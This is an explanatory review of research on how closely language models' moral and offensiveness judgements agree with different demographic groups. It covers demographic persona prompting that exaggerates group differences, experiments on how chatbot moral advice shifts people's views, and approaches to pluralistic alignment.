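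Alipour and colleagues argue that these factors also explain why the gaps vary between datasets. This is plausible, because the datasets differ in how annotators were recruited and texts were assigned. But the regression estimates a single effect of ethnicity for all five datasets, so it can't show whether the gaps become more similar once the factors are included. Two of the datasets also supply about 91% of the ratings.

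Here too, the result depends on the score used. In an additional test on two datasets, Mistral 7B matched Black annotators' exact ratings more often than White annotators', but correlated less with Black annotators' ratings. This can happen because a general difference in strictness affects exact matches but not correlation. In POPQUORN, Black annotators give higher offensiveness ratings on average (2.10 against 1.87). The difference in exact matches was no longer significant once the regression included the other factors.

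### When controlling for a factor hides a real difference

Controlling for a factor means comparing people who are alike on it. This is right if the factor differs between groups for reasons unrelated to their views, as when researchers give the groups different texts, but misleading if the factor is part of how the groups' views differ.

Suppose a post contains a coded insult and a model calls it harmless. Among people who readily see offence in such posts, 20% agree with the model, compared with 80% of everyone else. In group A, which is often the target of the insult, 60% of people readily see offence in such posts, compared with 20% in group B.

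| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive people who agree with the model | 20% | 20% |
| Other people who agree with the model | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the group that is sensitive | 60% | 20% |
| Whole group's agreement with the model | 44% | 68% |

The gap is zero after controlling for sensitivity, because equally sensitive people in both groups agree with the model equally often. But most people in group A still disagree with the model, and most people in group B agree with it. If group A's sensitivity comes from its experience of the insult, the regression explains how the gap arises but doesn't show that there is no gap.

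Now suppose that the groups are equally sensitive, but the researchers gave group A difficult texts 60% of the time and group B 20%. If people agree with the model on 20% of difficult texts and 80% of easy ones, the gap is again 44% against 68%. This time the gap is an artefact of how the researchers assigned the texts, and controlling for difficulty rightly removes it. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart from the regression alone, so they need to know where the difference in difficulty came from.

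Some evidence suggests that sensitivity to offensive language varies with people's values and identities. Davani and colleagues had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate social media comments and fill in a questionnaire about their moral concerns. How much people cared about purity and about preventing harm partly explained why regions differed in how offensive they found the comments. Controlling for these concerns would therefore remove part of a real regional difference. *Rating the Raters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that people rate comments differently when the comments target a group they identify with.

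In Alipour and colleagues' data, however, sensitive annotators agreed with the models more often. If Black annotators were more sensitive on average, as the POPQUORN ratings suggest, their sensitivity would have raised their agreement with the models. Controlling for sensitivity would then remove this effect and make the gap look larger. This may be one reason the gap grew for GPT-4o mini and Solar. The uncontrolled figure is more useful for someone who wants to know how often a model's ratings match those of Black annotators.

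Difficulty can also partly reflect demographics. The researchers measured it by how much annotators disagreed, and a text can divide annotators because Black and White people see it differently.

### Age, income and education

Alipour and colleagues did not test age, income or education. All five datasets record age, but the researchers chose gender and ethnicity because the datasets code these the same way and have enough people in each group. They found that most gaps don't repeat across datasets. This finding can't be extended to age, but it is a reason to distrust an age gap that appears in only one dataset.

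Schäfer and colleagues found that both models' offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN were further from those of older annotators, by about 0.01 points for each year of age. They describe their demographic effects as small, but a 40-year age difference adds up to about 0.4 points, twice the gap between Black and White annotators. Because the published figure is rounded, that total could be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. They found no age effect for politeness.

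Education had no significant effect on offensiveness. For politeness, the models' ratings were furthest from those of people who hadn't finished high school, but only 76 of the 11,151 ratings came from that group.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares models with groups defined by age, gender and region together. In most of its tests, the models were furthest from men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania. This is the opposite of the age pattern above, but the groups also differ in gender and region, so the result can't show whether age matters. In the remaining test, the closest groups varied by model.

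## Asking a model to judge as a member of a group

Demographic prompting means telling a model whose judgement to give. It is an obvious thing to try when a model's ratings are closer to White annotators' than to Black annotators'. For example, a company could ask the model to rate a comment as a Black woman would, instead of recruiting Black women. Santurkar and colleagues tried this with opinion polls in 2023 and got only modest gains. In 2026, Occhipinti and colleagues tested it on judgements of a text's tone and found that it often backfires with instruction-tuned models, whose ratings move further from Black annotators' when the prompt names that group. In tests on moral questions, models also exaggerate some differences between groups, especially political ones, and miss others.

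### 43,402 ratings and 23 models

The 971 annotators rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from POPQUORN, the politeness of 3,718 workplace emails, and the intimacy of 1,992 tweets. They gave 43,402 ratings on five-point scales, about six per text. The data include each person's gender, age, ethnicity and education, but not income. Occhipinti and colleagues left out groups with too few annotators, including Hispanic and non-binary people and those who had not finished high school.

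The 23 models have between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Eleven are base models, eleven are their instruction-tuned versions, and one is a tuned model with no base version in the test. None is among the strongest current models.

Each model first rated every text without demographic information, then rated it again after a line such as "You are 35 to 39 years old". Each line named one or two traits. The researchers used the Wasserstein score to compare the model's answer probabilities with the ratings from annotators in the named group. They measured the effect of naming the group as the change in this score.

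Four women rated a comment attacking old politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When prompted to answer as a woman, Llama 3.1 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Its score with the four women rose only from 0.64 to 0.67, because it replaced one narrow set of answers with another.

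### The default profile

When given no demographic information, all the base models and most of the tuned ones were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for tuned ones. On a five-point scale, 0.089 equals moving about 36% of the probability by one step. Averaged over the three tasks, every model was closest to college-educated annotators. Gaps between men and women were below 0.01 on average.

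Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, and most tuned models to the youngest. But in the US poll study, the base model davinci scored lowest with the oldest group. The closest age group also varies by task, so these results are weak evidence of a general age pattern.

The size of these gaps depends partly on how many people in a group rated each text. Most base models give evenly spread answers, which score higher with groups whose ratings are also spread out. A single rating can't be spread out, so groups with several raters per text look closer to these models.

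To check for this, Occhipinti and colleagues kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. The base models' gaps shrank considerably, and a few reversed. The tuned models' gaps also shrank, but all the tuned models were still closer to White annotators. The results for education were less stable. On offensiveness alone, 9 of the 12 tuned models were closest to annotators with a high-school education or less, so the closer match to college graduates doesn't extend to the task most like a moral judgement.

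### What happens when the prompt names a group

Naming the group improved the average score of 10 of the 11 base models, and the average effect was positive for every group. Among the 12 tuned models, the average score rose for five, fell for five and did not change for two. Larger models did not benefit more than smaller ones.

The average change in agreement for tuned models was near zero because increases for some groups offset decreases for others. Agreement rose slightly with White annotators, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree. It fell with women, Asian annotators, people with graduate degrees and, most of all, Black annotators (by 0.033). No age group showed a clear effect.

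Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that prompting helps majority groups and hurts minority groups. The results for ethnicity fit this conclusion better than those for education, where prompting helped people with less schooling and hurt those with the most.

Prompting reduced agreement mainly on offensiveness, where it fell by 0.074 with Black annotators, or about 0.3 steps on the scale, and by 0.035 each with women and Asian annotators. Agreement also fell when the prompt named two traits, by 0.087 for Black women. On politeness, prompting did not reduce agreement with any of the minority groups.

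The wording of the prompt matters too. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common ways of writing such prompts. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated their test as an interview in which the model's own turns state the traits. The effect on tuned models was now negative for all 16 groups, on average 0.020 lower than before. For Black annotators it fell by only 0.008, from −0.027 to −0.035 in this comparison. The negative effect for Black annotators therefore persists with different wording, but the positive effect for majority groups doesn't, and the difference between groups is smaller.

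### Exaggerated and invented differences

To find out why prompting backfires, the researchers measured how far each group's average rating is from the average of all annotators, and how far the prompt moves the model's average. The table compares the two for offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

| Group | Group's actual difference | Shift in tuned models | Shift in base models |
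|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |

Black annotators rate comments 0.052 higher than annotators in general, but naming them in the prompt raises the tuned models' ratings by 0.080, about 50% more than the actual difference. Women's ratings hardly differ from the average, yet naming women raises the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as a stereotype, with the prompt triggering an expectation that the group takes offence easily, whether or not it does.

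The result for women is better evidence because about half of all annotators are women. It is therefore fairly certain that there is no real difference, and the models can't have learned the 0.039 change from a true pattern in these ratings. A general tendency to give higher offensiveness ratings whenever a prompt mentions identity can't explain it either, because naming men left the ratings almost unchanged. The figure for Black annotators is less certain, since only 251 people rated offensiveness and few of them were Black.

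Whether exaggeration makes agreement worse depends on where the model's ratings start. Suppose all annotators average 0.20 and Black annotators average 0.252. A shift of 0.080 would move a model that starts at 0.20 to 0.280, reducing its distance from Black annotators from 0.052 to 0.028. The same shift would move a model that starts at 0.30 to 0.380, increasing the distance from 0.048 to 0.128. The prompt lowers agreement because many tuned models already rate comments as too offensive, and it raises their ratings further. Across models and prompts, the more a prompt raised the offensiveness ratings, the more agreement fell, with a correlation of −0.93.

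The same mechanism improved agreement on politeness. Without a named group, the models' average politeness rating was 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people. Most prompts that named a group raised this average, which brought the models closer to nearly everyone's ratings. But only 5 of 11 prompts moved the ratings in the direction the named group actually differs.

Occhipinti and colleagues also cite Asian annotators as a case where the prompt moves models the wrong way. These annotators rate emails as 0.027 less polite than average, but naming them in the prompt raises the tuned models' ratings by 0.029. Naming White annotators raises the ratings by more, 0.051, so the models rate emails 0.022 lower as an Asian annotator than as a White one, close to the real difference of 0.026. The ratings move the wrong way for Asian annotators only because the prompt raises ratings in general, so this is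 weaker evidence of a stereotype than it seems.

### Is instruction tuning the cause?

Each base model and its tuned version share the same pretraining, so the pretraining text alone can't explain why they respond differently to the prompts. This makes the comparison better evidence about cause than most comparisons between models. It doesn't show which part of the later training is responsible, because that training can include written demonstrations, human ratings and safety training. The researchers also used a chat format to prompt the tuned models and plain text to prompt the base models, which could account for some of the difference.

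It also doesn't show that base models understand the groups. Their scores started 0.077 lower on average, so they had more room to improve, and part of their gain on offensiveness came from lowering ratings that were too high for almost everyone. Comparing the ratings under two group prompts removes such general shifts. Black annotators rate comments 0.070 more offensive than White annotators do, and prompts naming the two groups produce a difference of 0.075 in base models and 0.106 in tuned ones. On this measure, tuning exaggerated a difference that base models had reproduced accurately. But on politeness, Black annotators give ratings 0.029 higher than White annotators do, while naming Black annotators in the prompt instead of White ones lowers the ratings by 0.032 in base models and 0.048 in tuned ones. Since base models make this error too, tuning can't be its source.

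*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence that tuning makes models less adaptable. It tested three of the same pairs of models on tasks where a model has to adapt to a person or a pattern from examples in the prompt. The tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. The researchers then trained the base models on data from more than 40 sources in which many answers were valid. On new multiple-choice tasks, the resulting models were at least as accurate as the base models in 13 of 15 comparisons. Later training therefore doesn't have to make models less adaptable, though these tasks supplied examples of people's answers and not just a demographic label.

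### Who a self-driving car should spare

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that asks people whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. Its data show how much groups of people differ on these dilemmas. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gave three models 10,000 such dilemmas and 14 personas (descriptions of the person to answer as). The personas formed seven opposing pairs, such as someone who earns more than $80,000 a year and someone who earns less than $10,000.

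For each persona, the researchers calculated nine preferences, such as how much more often the model saves the young than the old. A preference runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the preferences of two opposing personas, the distance between them is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

The table compares these distances with those between the corresponding groups of people.

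| Pair | People | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older and younger | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Women and men | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Western and Eastern countries | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Conservative and progressive | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| High-school education and PhD | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Not religious and very religious | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| High and low income | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

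People differ most by age, but GPT-4o gave almost the same answers when asked to judge as an old person and as a young one. Conservatives and progressives differ little on these dilemmas, but GPT-4o's answers as a conservative and as a progressive were four times as far apart as people's. As a progressive, it preferred to save people of lower social status, which no group of people did. It also exaggerated the differences by education and income, though less. Random variation tends to increase these differences, so it may account for some of the exaggeration by income, but it can't explain why GPT-4o's answers differed so little by age.

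The human data come from visitors to a website, most of them under 30, and the "older" group starts at 32. The true age difference in the population could therefore be even larger. The results for the third model, Llama 2, are hard to interpret because it gave a clear choice in only 7% of cases when asked to judge as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person.

### 200 personas with similar answers

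Models also seem to give moral answers that hardly depend on who they are told to be. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, gave seven models two questionnaires on morals and values, each with 200 random personas that combined age, income, education, religion, occupation, country and other traits. On average, about 60% of a model's answers to a question were the same option, out of six.

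Answers clustered most on questions about harm and fairness, where about 90% fell on two neighbouring options, compared with about 66% for authority and 62% for purity. The persona's religion made a large difference to answers about tradition, which averaged 2.48 on the six-point scale for non-religious personas and 4.32 for Orthodox ones. The persona's sex made almost no difference.

Lee and colleagues call this stability inertia and consider it desirable on some subjects. A model that became more tolerant of harm when told that someone was poor would be discriminating against poor people rather than representing them. But Lee and colleagues see inertia as a failure to represent people when the subject is authority or tradition, on which human groups do differ.

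The study didn't compare the models' answers with those of real people who have the same traits, so it can't show that the answers vary too little. For example, people from most groups may well agree with the item that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with new sets of 200 personas and found correlations of about 0.99 between the average answers. They take this as evidence that the lean comes from the models. But averages over 200 random people would also be very similar across samples, even if the individuals disagreed widely.

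Two studies found that some persona traits had little effect on models' moral judgements. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 131 ethical scenarios and 1,144 personas, each with up to 26 traits. The persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in the moral answers. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports weak differences between personas that varied in age, gender and student status. Neither study had answers from matching groups of people to compare with these effects.

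The result on ideology seems to contradict the Moral Machine test, where politics had the largest effect. A likely reason is that the Moral Machine prompts gave only one trait, so a model told it was a conservative had nothing else to base a persona on. In a description with 26 traits, politics is one detail among many. The models and questions also differed, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

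### Liberal and conservative characters

Adding detail can make the exaggeration worse when all the details are typical of the same group. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) had four models rate their agreement with statements about five moral foundations, including authority and purity. The models answered with no role, as a liberal, as a conservative, and as 28 invented characters, 14 for each ideology. The researchers based the characters on traits that Pew's surveys associate with each side. One is a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in Iowa and did not go to college.

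They compared the answers with those of 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives from a study published in 2009. When the prompt only named the ideology, the models' agreement with statements about authority was 0.44 points higher than real conservatives' on a six-point scale. With the conservative characters, it was 1.38 points higher, or 2.64 standard deviations. For purity, the differences were 0.49 and 1.38 points. The liberal characters agreed with the authority statements 0.54 points less than real liberals did.

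Some of this overshoot may be reasonable. A person with seven or eight typically conservative traits is probably more conservative than the average conservative. The descriptions also go beyond demographics. For example, the shop owner's description includes Protestant values that emphasise hard work and family responsibility. The human answers are also old. In addition, the published prompt uses a scale from 0 to 5, while the paper describes one from 1 to 6. If the researchers didn't correct for this, every gap between models and people is off by a point. The mismatch wouldn't affect the difference between naming an ideology and describing a character, which is nearly a point for both authority and purity.

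When given no role, the four models together agreed with statements about authority more than even real conservatives did. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) tested several newer models on a similar questionnaire and found a very different default profile, with average ratings of 4.41 for fairness and 4.11 for care but only 2.55 for authority and 1.95 for purity. These ratings are closer to Kirgis's results. A default profile found with one set of models and prompts may therefore not hold for another.

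### When prompting helps and what works better

Prompting works better when it asks a model to estimate a large group's opinion than when it asks the model to play a member of the group. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They checked the estimates against the answers of at least 50 members of each group. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the combined answers of three to five women.

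That standard is easy to meet, because a few yes-or-no answers give a poor estimate of a whole group's view. If 30% of women find a comment toxic, the share among four randomly chosen women is typically off by about 23 percentage points. But many datasets have only a few ratings per group, and a model's estimate could be more accurate than those.

The estimates were worse for smaller and more narrowly defined groups, which are often the hardest to recruit. Letting the models reason before answering often increased their errors, apparently because they began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people think. Most models were also worse than people at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. A model can estimate a group's average well by judging the comment well, without capturing how the group differs from others.

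A person's own past judgements predict what they think far better than their demographics do. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, the same collection Occhipinti and colleagues used. In one version, they gave the model each annotator's age, gender, ethnicity and education. In another, they gave it only an identification number for each annotator, which let it learn how that person tends to rate. The identification number improved predictions much more than the traits did, and adding the traits to it brought no further gain.

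The traits hardly helped for people whose ratings the model had not seen in training. Even for annotators it had seen, most of the benefit came from those with a combination of traits that nobody else shared. The model was using the combination to identify the person, not learning how, for example, older women differ from younger men.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues found a similar order in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025). Examples of a person's earlier ratings predicted their other ratings best. A short description of the person's values, which a model wrote from those examples, was second best and kept more than 70% of the useful information. Demographics helped little except on Pew's opinion questions, where they included political affiliation. The study's one large dataset of moral judgements had no demographic information, so the comparison with demographics uses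 data on political opinions, hate speech and the safety of chatbot conversations.

Both methods need ratings from the person in question, so someone who wants to know how an unfamiliar group judges a text still has to ask some of its members.

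## Does unequal agreement under-represent minorities?

Several studies treat unequal agreement as a problem for minorities. Galarnyk and colleagues, for example, suggest that models may leave out minority perceptions. But a gap in agreement doesn't harm anyone by itself. To get from the gap to the harm, the argument needs four premises:

1. Models' moral judgements are closer to those of some groups than to those of others.
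2. Many people ask models for moral advice, or are subject to decisions that models make.
3. The advice changes people's opinions, or the decisions affect their lives.
4. The groups that models agree with least are worse off as a result.

Experiments now provide good evidence that advice from a model changes moral judgements, at least in the short term. The evidence that this harms some groups more than others is much weaker, and the groups that models agree with least are not always minorities.

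### Who asks models for advice?

Most of the gaps in agreement are small. The gap between the best- and worst-off Europeans, for example, is about 6% of the average agreement score. Gaps measured with survey questions may also not appear when models give advice. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on the same moral conflicts in different forms. Retelling a conflict from another point of view often changed the verdict, but of all the changes tested, asking for the verdict in a different way reversed it most often. A user who describes a quarrel in the first person may therefore get an answer that a survey would not predict.

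In a Pew survey of 5,119 people, 49% of American adults said they use AI chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Newsday reports on a poll by Elon University and The Washington Post in which 27% of Americans took personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots. That category includes entertainment and romantic chats, so the share who ask for moral advice is probably smaller.

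Almost 40% of adults under 50 used chatbots in this way, more than twice the share among older adults. If models do agree less with older people, the people they agree with least are also less likely to ask them for advice.

Models can still affect people who never open a chatbot. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls these people indirect stakeholders and gives the example of patients whose doctor uses a model to take notes. People whose comments are deleted by an automated moderation system are also indirect stakeholders.

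### Experiments on moral advice

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three UK experiments on everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who would pay $300. Participants marked what the person should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the generous one).

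In one experiment, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o that favoured either a selfish or a generous option. Those who read the selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read the generous advice. Some were told that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the label made no significant difference to their answers.

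In another study, 490 people answered a dilemma both before and after getting advice from a chatbot. Selfish advice moved their answers by about 18 points and generous advice by 6 to 11. Half of them had first used a version of the chatbot that gave useless advice, such as recommending daily interpretive dance for a team whose members weren't doing their share. This half trusted the chatbot less than the other half did, but its advice on the dilemma moved their answers about as much.

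The researchers then gave 663 people selfish advice with sensible reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as a claim that alien observers reward shrewd laptop sales. Advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the advice and sensible reasons moved them about 10, but the difference was not statistically significant. Absurd reasons made answers about 7 points more generous. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a recommendation if it seems good enough, and don't weigh the reasons closely. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, also found that users accepted advice without reasons as readily as advice with them.

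These participants answered immediately after reading the advice, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested this with two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. Each of 124 participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one version. Afterwards, those who had talked to the rule-based version leaned more towards rules than the others, by 0.90 standard deviations. Two weeks later, the difference was 0.53. The difference in inclination to judge by consequences fell from 0.98 to 0.73. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so the differences may have lasted partly because they remembered their earlier answers.

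Lyu and colleagues also asked 274 Americans about 11 new policies after similar conversations. The rule-based version made people more inclined to judge by rules, and people more inclined to do so were less willing to vote for the policies, which included abortion rights and mandatory vaccination. This estimates one way the conversations could affect votes, and doesn't show that total support fell. The version that argued from consequences had no such effect.

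*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also reports effects after two weeks, but from a weaker design. Its 53 participants, mostly young adults in Hong Kong, rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 47 who returned, ratings that started high fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8 two weeks later.

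The chatbot therefore always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings also tend to drift when people answer again. The control ratings started near the middle, so they had less room to drift. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but a chatbot that sometimes pushed people away from the middle would have been a better test.

Both teams told their chatbots to argue for one side, which developers of ordinary assistants don't usually do. In an early experiment reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, ChatGPT gave advice both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. Such inconsistent advice can sway individuals without moving a whole population in one direction.

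People also hear from others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, advice shifted people's choices temporarily, but they often went back towards their original preferences after hearing an alternative. The authors doubt that isolated recommendations change moral priorities for long.

AI seems to influence people's judgements even when they distrust it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI, but still tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice.

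### Are some groups worse off?

A gap in agreement could lead to unequal influence if people change their minds more when a model disagrees with them. Wolff found that moral decisions were much less stable when advice opposed a person's first choice. But Liu and Moore found in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* that people's trust in an AI's verdict and their willingness to act on it depend on how well it fits their existing beliefs. A group that often disagrees with a model might therefore change its mind more often or stop listening to the model. Lyu and colleagues did not test whether some kinds of people are easier to influence than others.

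If all groups are equally easy to influence, a small gap in agreement makes only a small difference to how many judgements each group changes. Suppose a model disagrees with richer users on 35 of every 100 questions and with poorer users on 40, and that one disagreement in five changes the user's mind. Richer users then change 7 judgements and poorer users 8. The model moves both groups towards its own views by much more than the difference between them. In this example, the loss of variety in moral views would be a bigger concern than the inequality.

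The argument is stronger when a model makes decisions, because its judgements then take effect without persuading anyone. If a website deletes only the comments that a model considers offensive, and Black users find more comments offensive than the model does, they will see some comments that they would have wanted deleted. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) distinguishes such harms, which arise when biased output feeds into decisions, from harms of representation, such as leaving a group out of generated text or stereotyping it. A model can stereotype a group whose survey answers it matches well, so agreement scores are poor evidence about harms of representation.

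### Three meanings of "minority"

"Minority" can mean a group with few members, a disadvantaged group, or the people who hold a rare opinion. People who argue that unequal agreement under-represents minorities often switch between these meanings, which refer to different people.

Most American adults don't have a bachelor's degree, so a model that agrees best with graduates over-represents a minority. The same is true of a model that agrees best with people who have high incomes, since they are also few. This may still be unfair, because poorer and less educated people often have less influence elsewhere too, but it doesn't under-represent a numerical minority. The concern about minorities applies better to Black Americans, who are both relatively few and disadvantaged. People in any of these groups can hold rare opinions.

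Models can also leave out beliefs that most people hold. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 75–80% of the world's population identifies with a religion. The researchers asked 27 models 150 everyday questions, such as how to save a marriage after infidelity, and checked whether each answer brought up religion, for example by naming a faith or suggesting prayer or a talk with a priest. The models mentioned religion less often than 1,125 surveyed Americans expected, especially on practical matters such as grief and family conflict.

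The result partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. They started with 343 and kept the 150 where models fell furthest short of people's expectations. The test can therefore show on which subjects models leave religion out, but it overstates how often they do so in general.

### When 70% approve and 30% disapprove

Suppose 70% of people approve of some action and 30% disapprove. A model that always answers "approve" matches everyone in the larger group and no one in the smaller one. A model that answers "approve" 70% of the time and "disapprove" 30% of the time matches an approving person 70% of the time and a disapproving person 30% of the time. Overall, it matches people 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% for the model that always answers "approve".

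No mixture of answers can match people more than 70% of the time, because changing an answer from "approve" to "disapprove" gains a match with 30% of people and loses one with 70%. A developer who trains a model to match as many individual answers as possible therefore pushes it towards the majority view, even if nobody means to exclude the minority. The Wasserstein score reverses the ranking, since the proportional model scores a perfect 1 and the majority model scores 0.70.

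Which model is better depends on how much weight the worst-served people should get. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, give a family of formulas for this choice. If $j_i$ is how well a model serves person $i$, and there are $n$ people, the model's overall score is

$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{j_1^{1-\alpha}+j_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

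A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to the people whom the model serves worst. With $\alpha = 0$, the score is the ordinary average. With $\alpha = 1$, where the formula would divide by zero, the score is instead the geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails anyone completely. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the score comes to depend only on the worst-served person. The table applies these scores to the example, where $j_i$ is the chance that the model gives person $i$'s own answer.

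| How often the model says "approve" | Match with the 70% | Match with the 30% | Average | Geometric mean | Worst-served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 58% | 54% | 30% |
| Half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each model does best on one of the three scores. The model that flips a coin treats the two groups equally only because it disagrees with everyone half the time. It would also be unreliable for advice, since someone who asked the same question twice could get opposite answers.

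### Should models match people's judgements at all?

Neuman (2026) objects in *Justice After Identity* that popularity doesn't make a judgement right. A discriminatory policy can have strong public support and still be unjust. It is not a defect for a model to agree less with people who hold a common prejudice if the model rejects that prejudice.

This is a good reason not to demand equal agreement on every question, but it doesn't justify the existing gaps. If the support of a majority can't make a judgement right, the support of wealthy graduates can't either, so developers who want to defend a model's judgements need to give other reasons.

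They might reply that educated people know more about some of the questions. For example, if graduates oppose spanking because they have read research on its effects, a model that agrees with them may reflect that research. But graduates also share an outlook they acquired at school and work. Neuman notes that a model's emphasis on rights, inclusion and tolerance may reflect the professional norms of educational and technology institutions, and warns against treating those norms as neutral.

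Researchers could partly separate the two explanations by giving people with and without degrees the same information and asking them again. If the gap between their answers closed, a difference in knowledge would probably explain it. If the gap stayed the same, the two groups would more likely be weighing the same facts differently.

Another objection is that some groups disagree too much for one model to match them all. For example, no single answer about spanking suits both atheists and White evangelical Protestants. Neuman also cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no way of combining people's rankings of three or more options meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. With only two options, as in the 70/30 example, majority rule does meet them, but the minority still loses. A developer can't prevent that, but can check whether the same group loses on many questions.

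Neuman also offers a more hopeful hypothesis, that a model might come closer than people do to an impartial judgement. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice as if they didn't know their own class, race or religion. People can't forget these things, but a model has no class or race of its own and has learned from the writing of many kinds of people. Neuman allows that models may instead repeat the outlook of dominant institutions. Unequal agreement fits that explanation, but it doesn't rule out impartiality, because an impartial judge could also agree with some groups more than others.

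A model can, however, avoid taking a side by telling the user that most people approve, that a sizeable minority disapproves, and why. In experiments by Landes and colleagues, a recommendation without reasons was about as persuasive as one with them, so leaving out the recommendation might remove much of the model's influence, though they didn't test this.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues call a model pluralistic if it can represent a range of values and perspectives, and distinguish three ways of doing so.

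An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or a significant part of the population would agree with it. In the 70/30 example, the model would describe both views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time.

This suits advice, but someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. If too many are included, a fringe view can appear as well supported as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that the models of the time were not good at this. Later models are much better at estimating public opinion, so the suggestion is now more practical.

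One earlier system produced answers that present several views by combining a general model with several models of particular communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that trains a single small model to produce such answers on its own. Dhingra observes that current models already tend to put several views into one answer, which leaves less variety between answers. If every user gets the same list of views, no user will see a view that the list leaves out.

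A steerable model answers from whichever perspective the user requests, such as a school of philosophy or a religious tradition. Developers have to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label can lead the model to stereotype the people it describes. The results of demographic prompting suggest that such stereotyping is a real problem.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, like the model that approves 70% of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey. But a model that gave advice this way would repeat harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them, and the advice each user got would depend on chance. The developer would also have to choose a population, and there is no obvious choice for a chatbot with users all over the world.

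Listing several views doesn't help when a model has to act. A moderation system can set out the arguments for deleting a comment, but it must then delete the comment or leave it up. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give the people who will disagree with that decision.

### Letting the public write the principles

Developers can involve the public in such decisions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The trial built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution.

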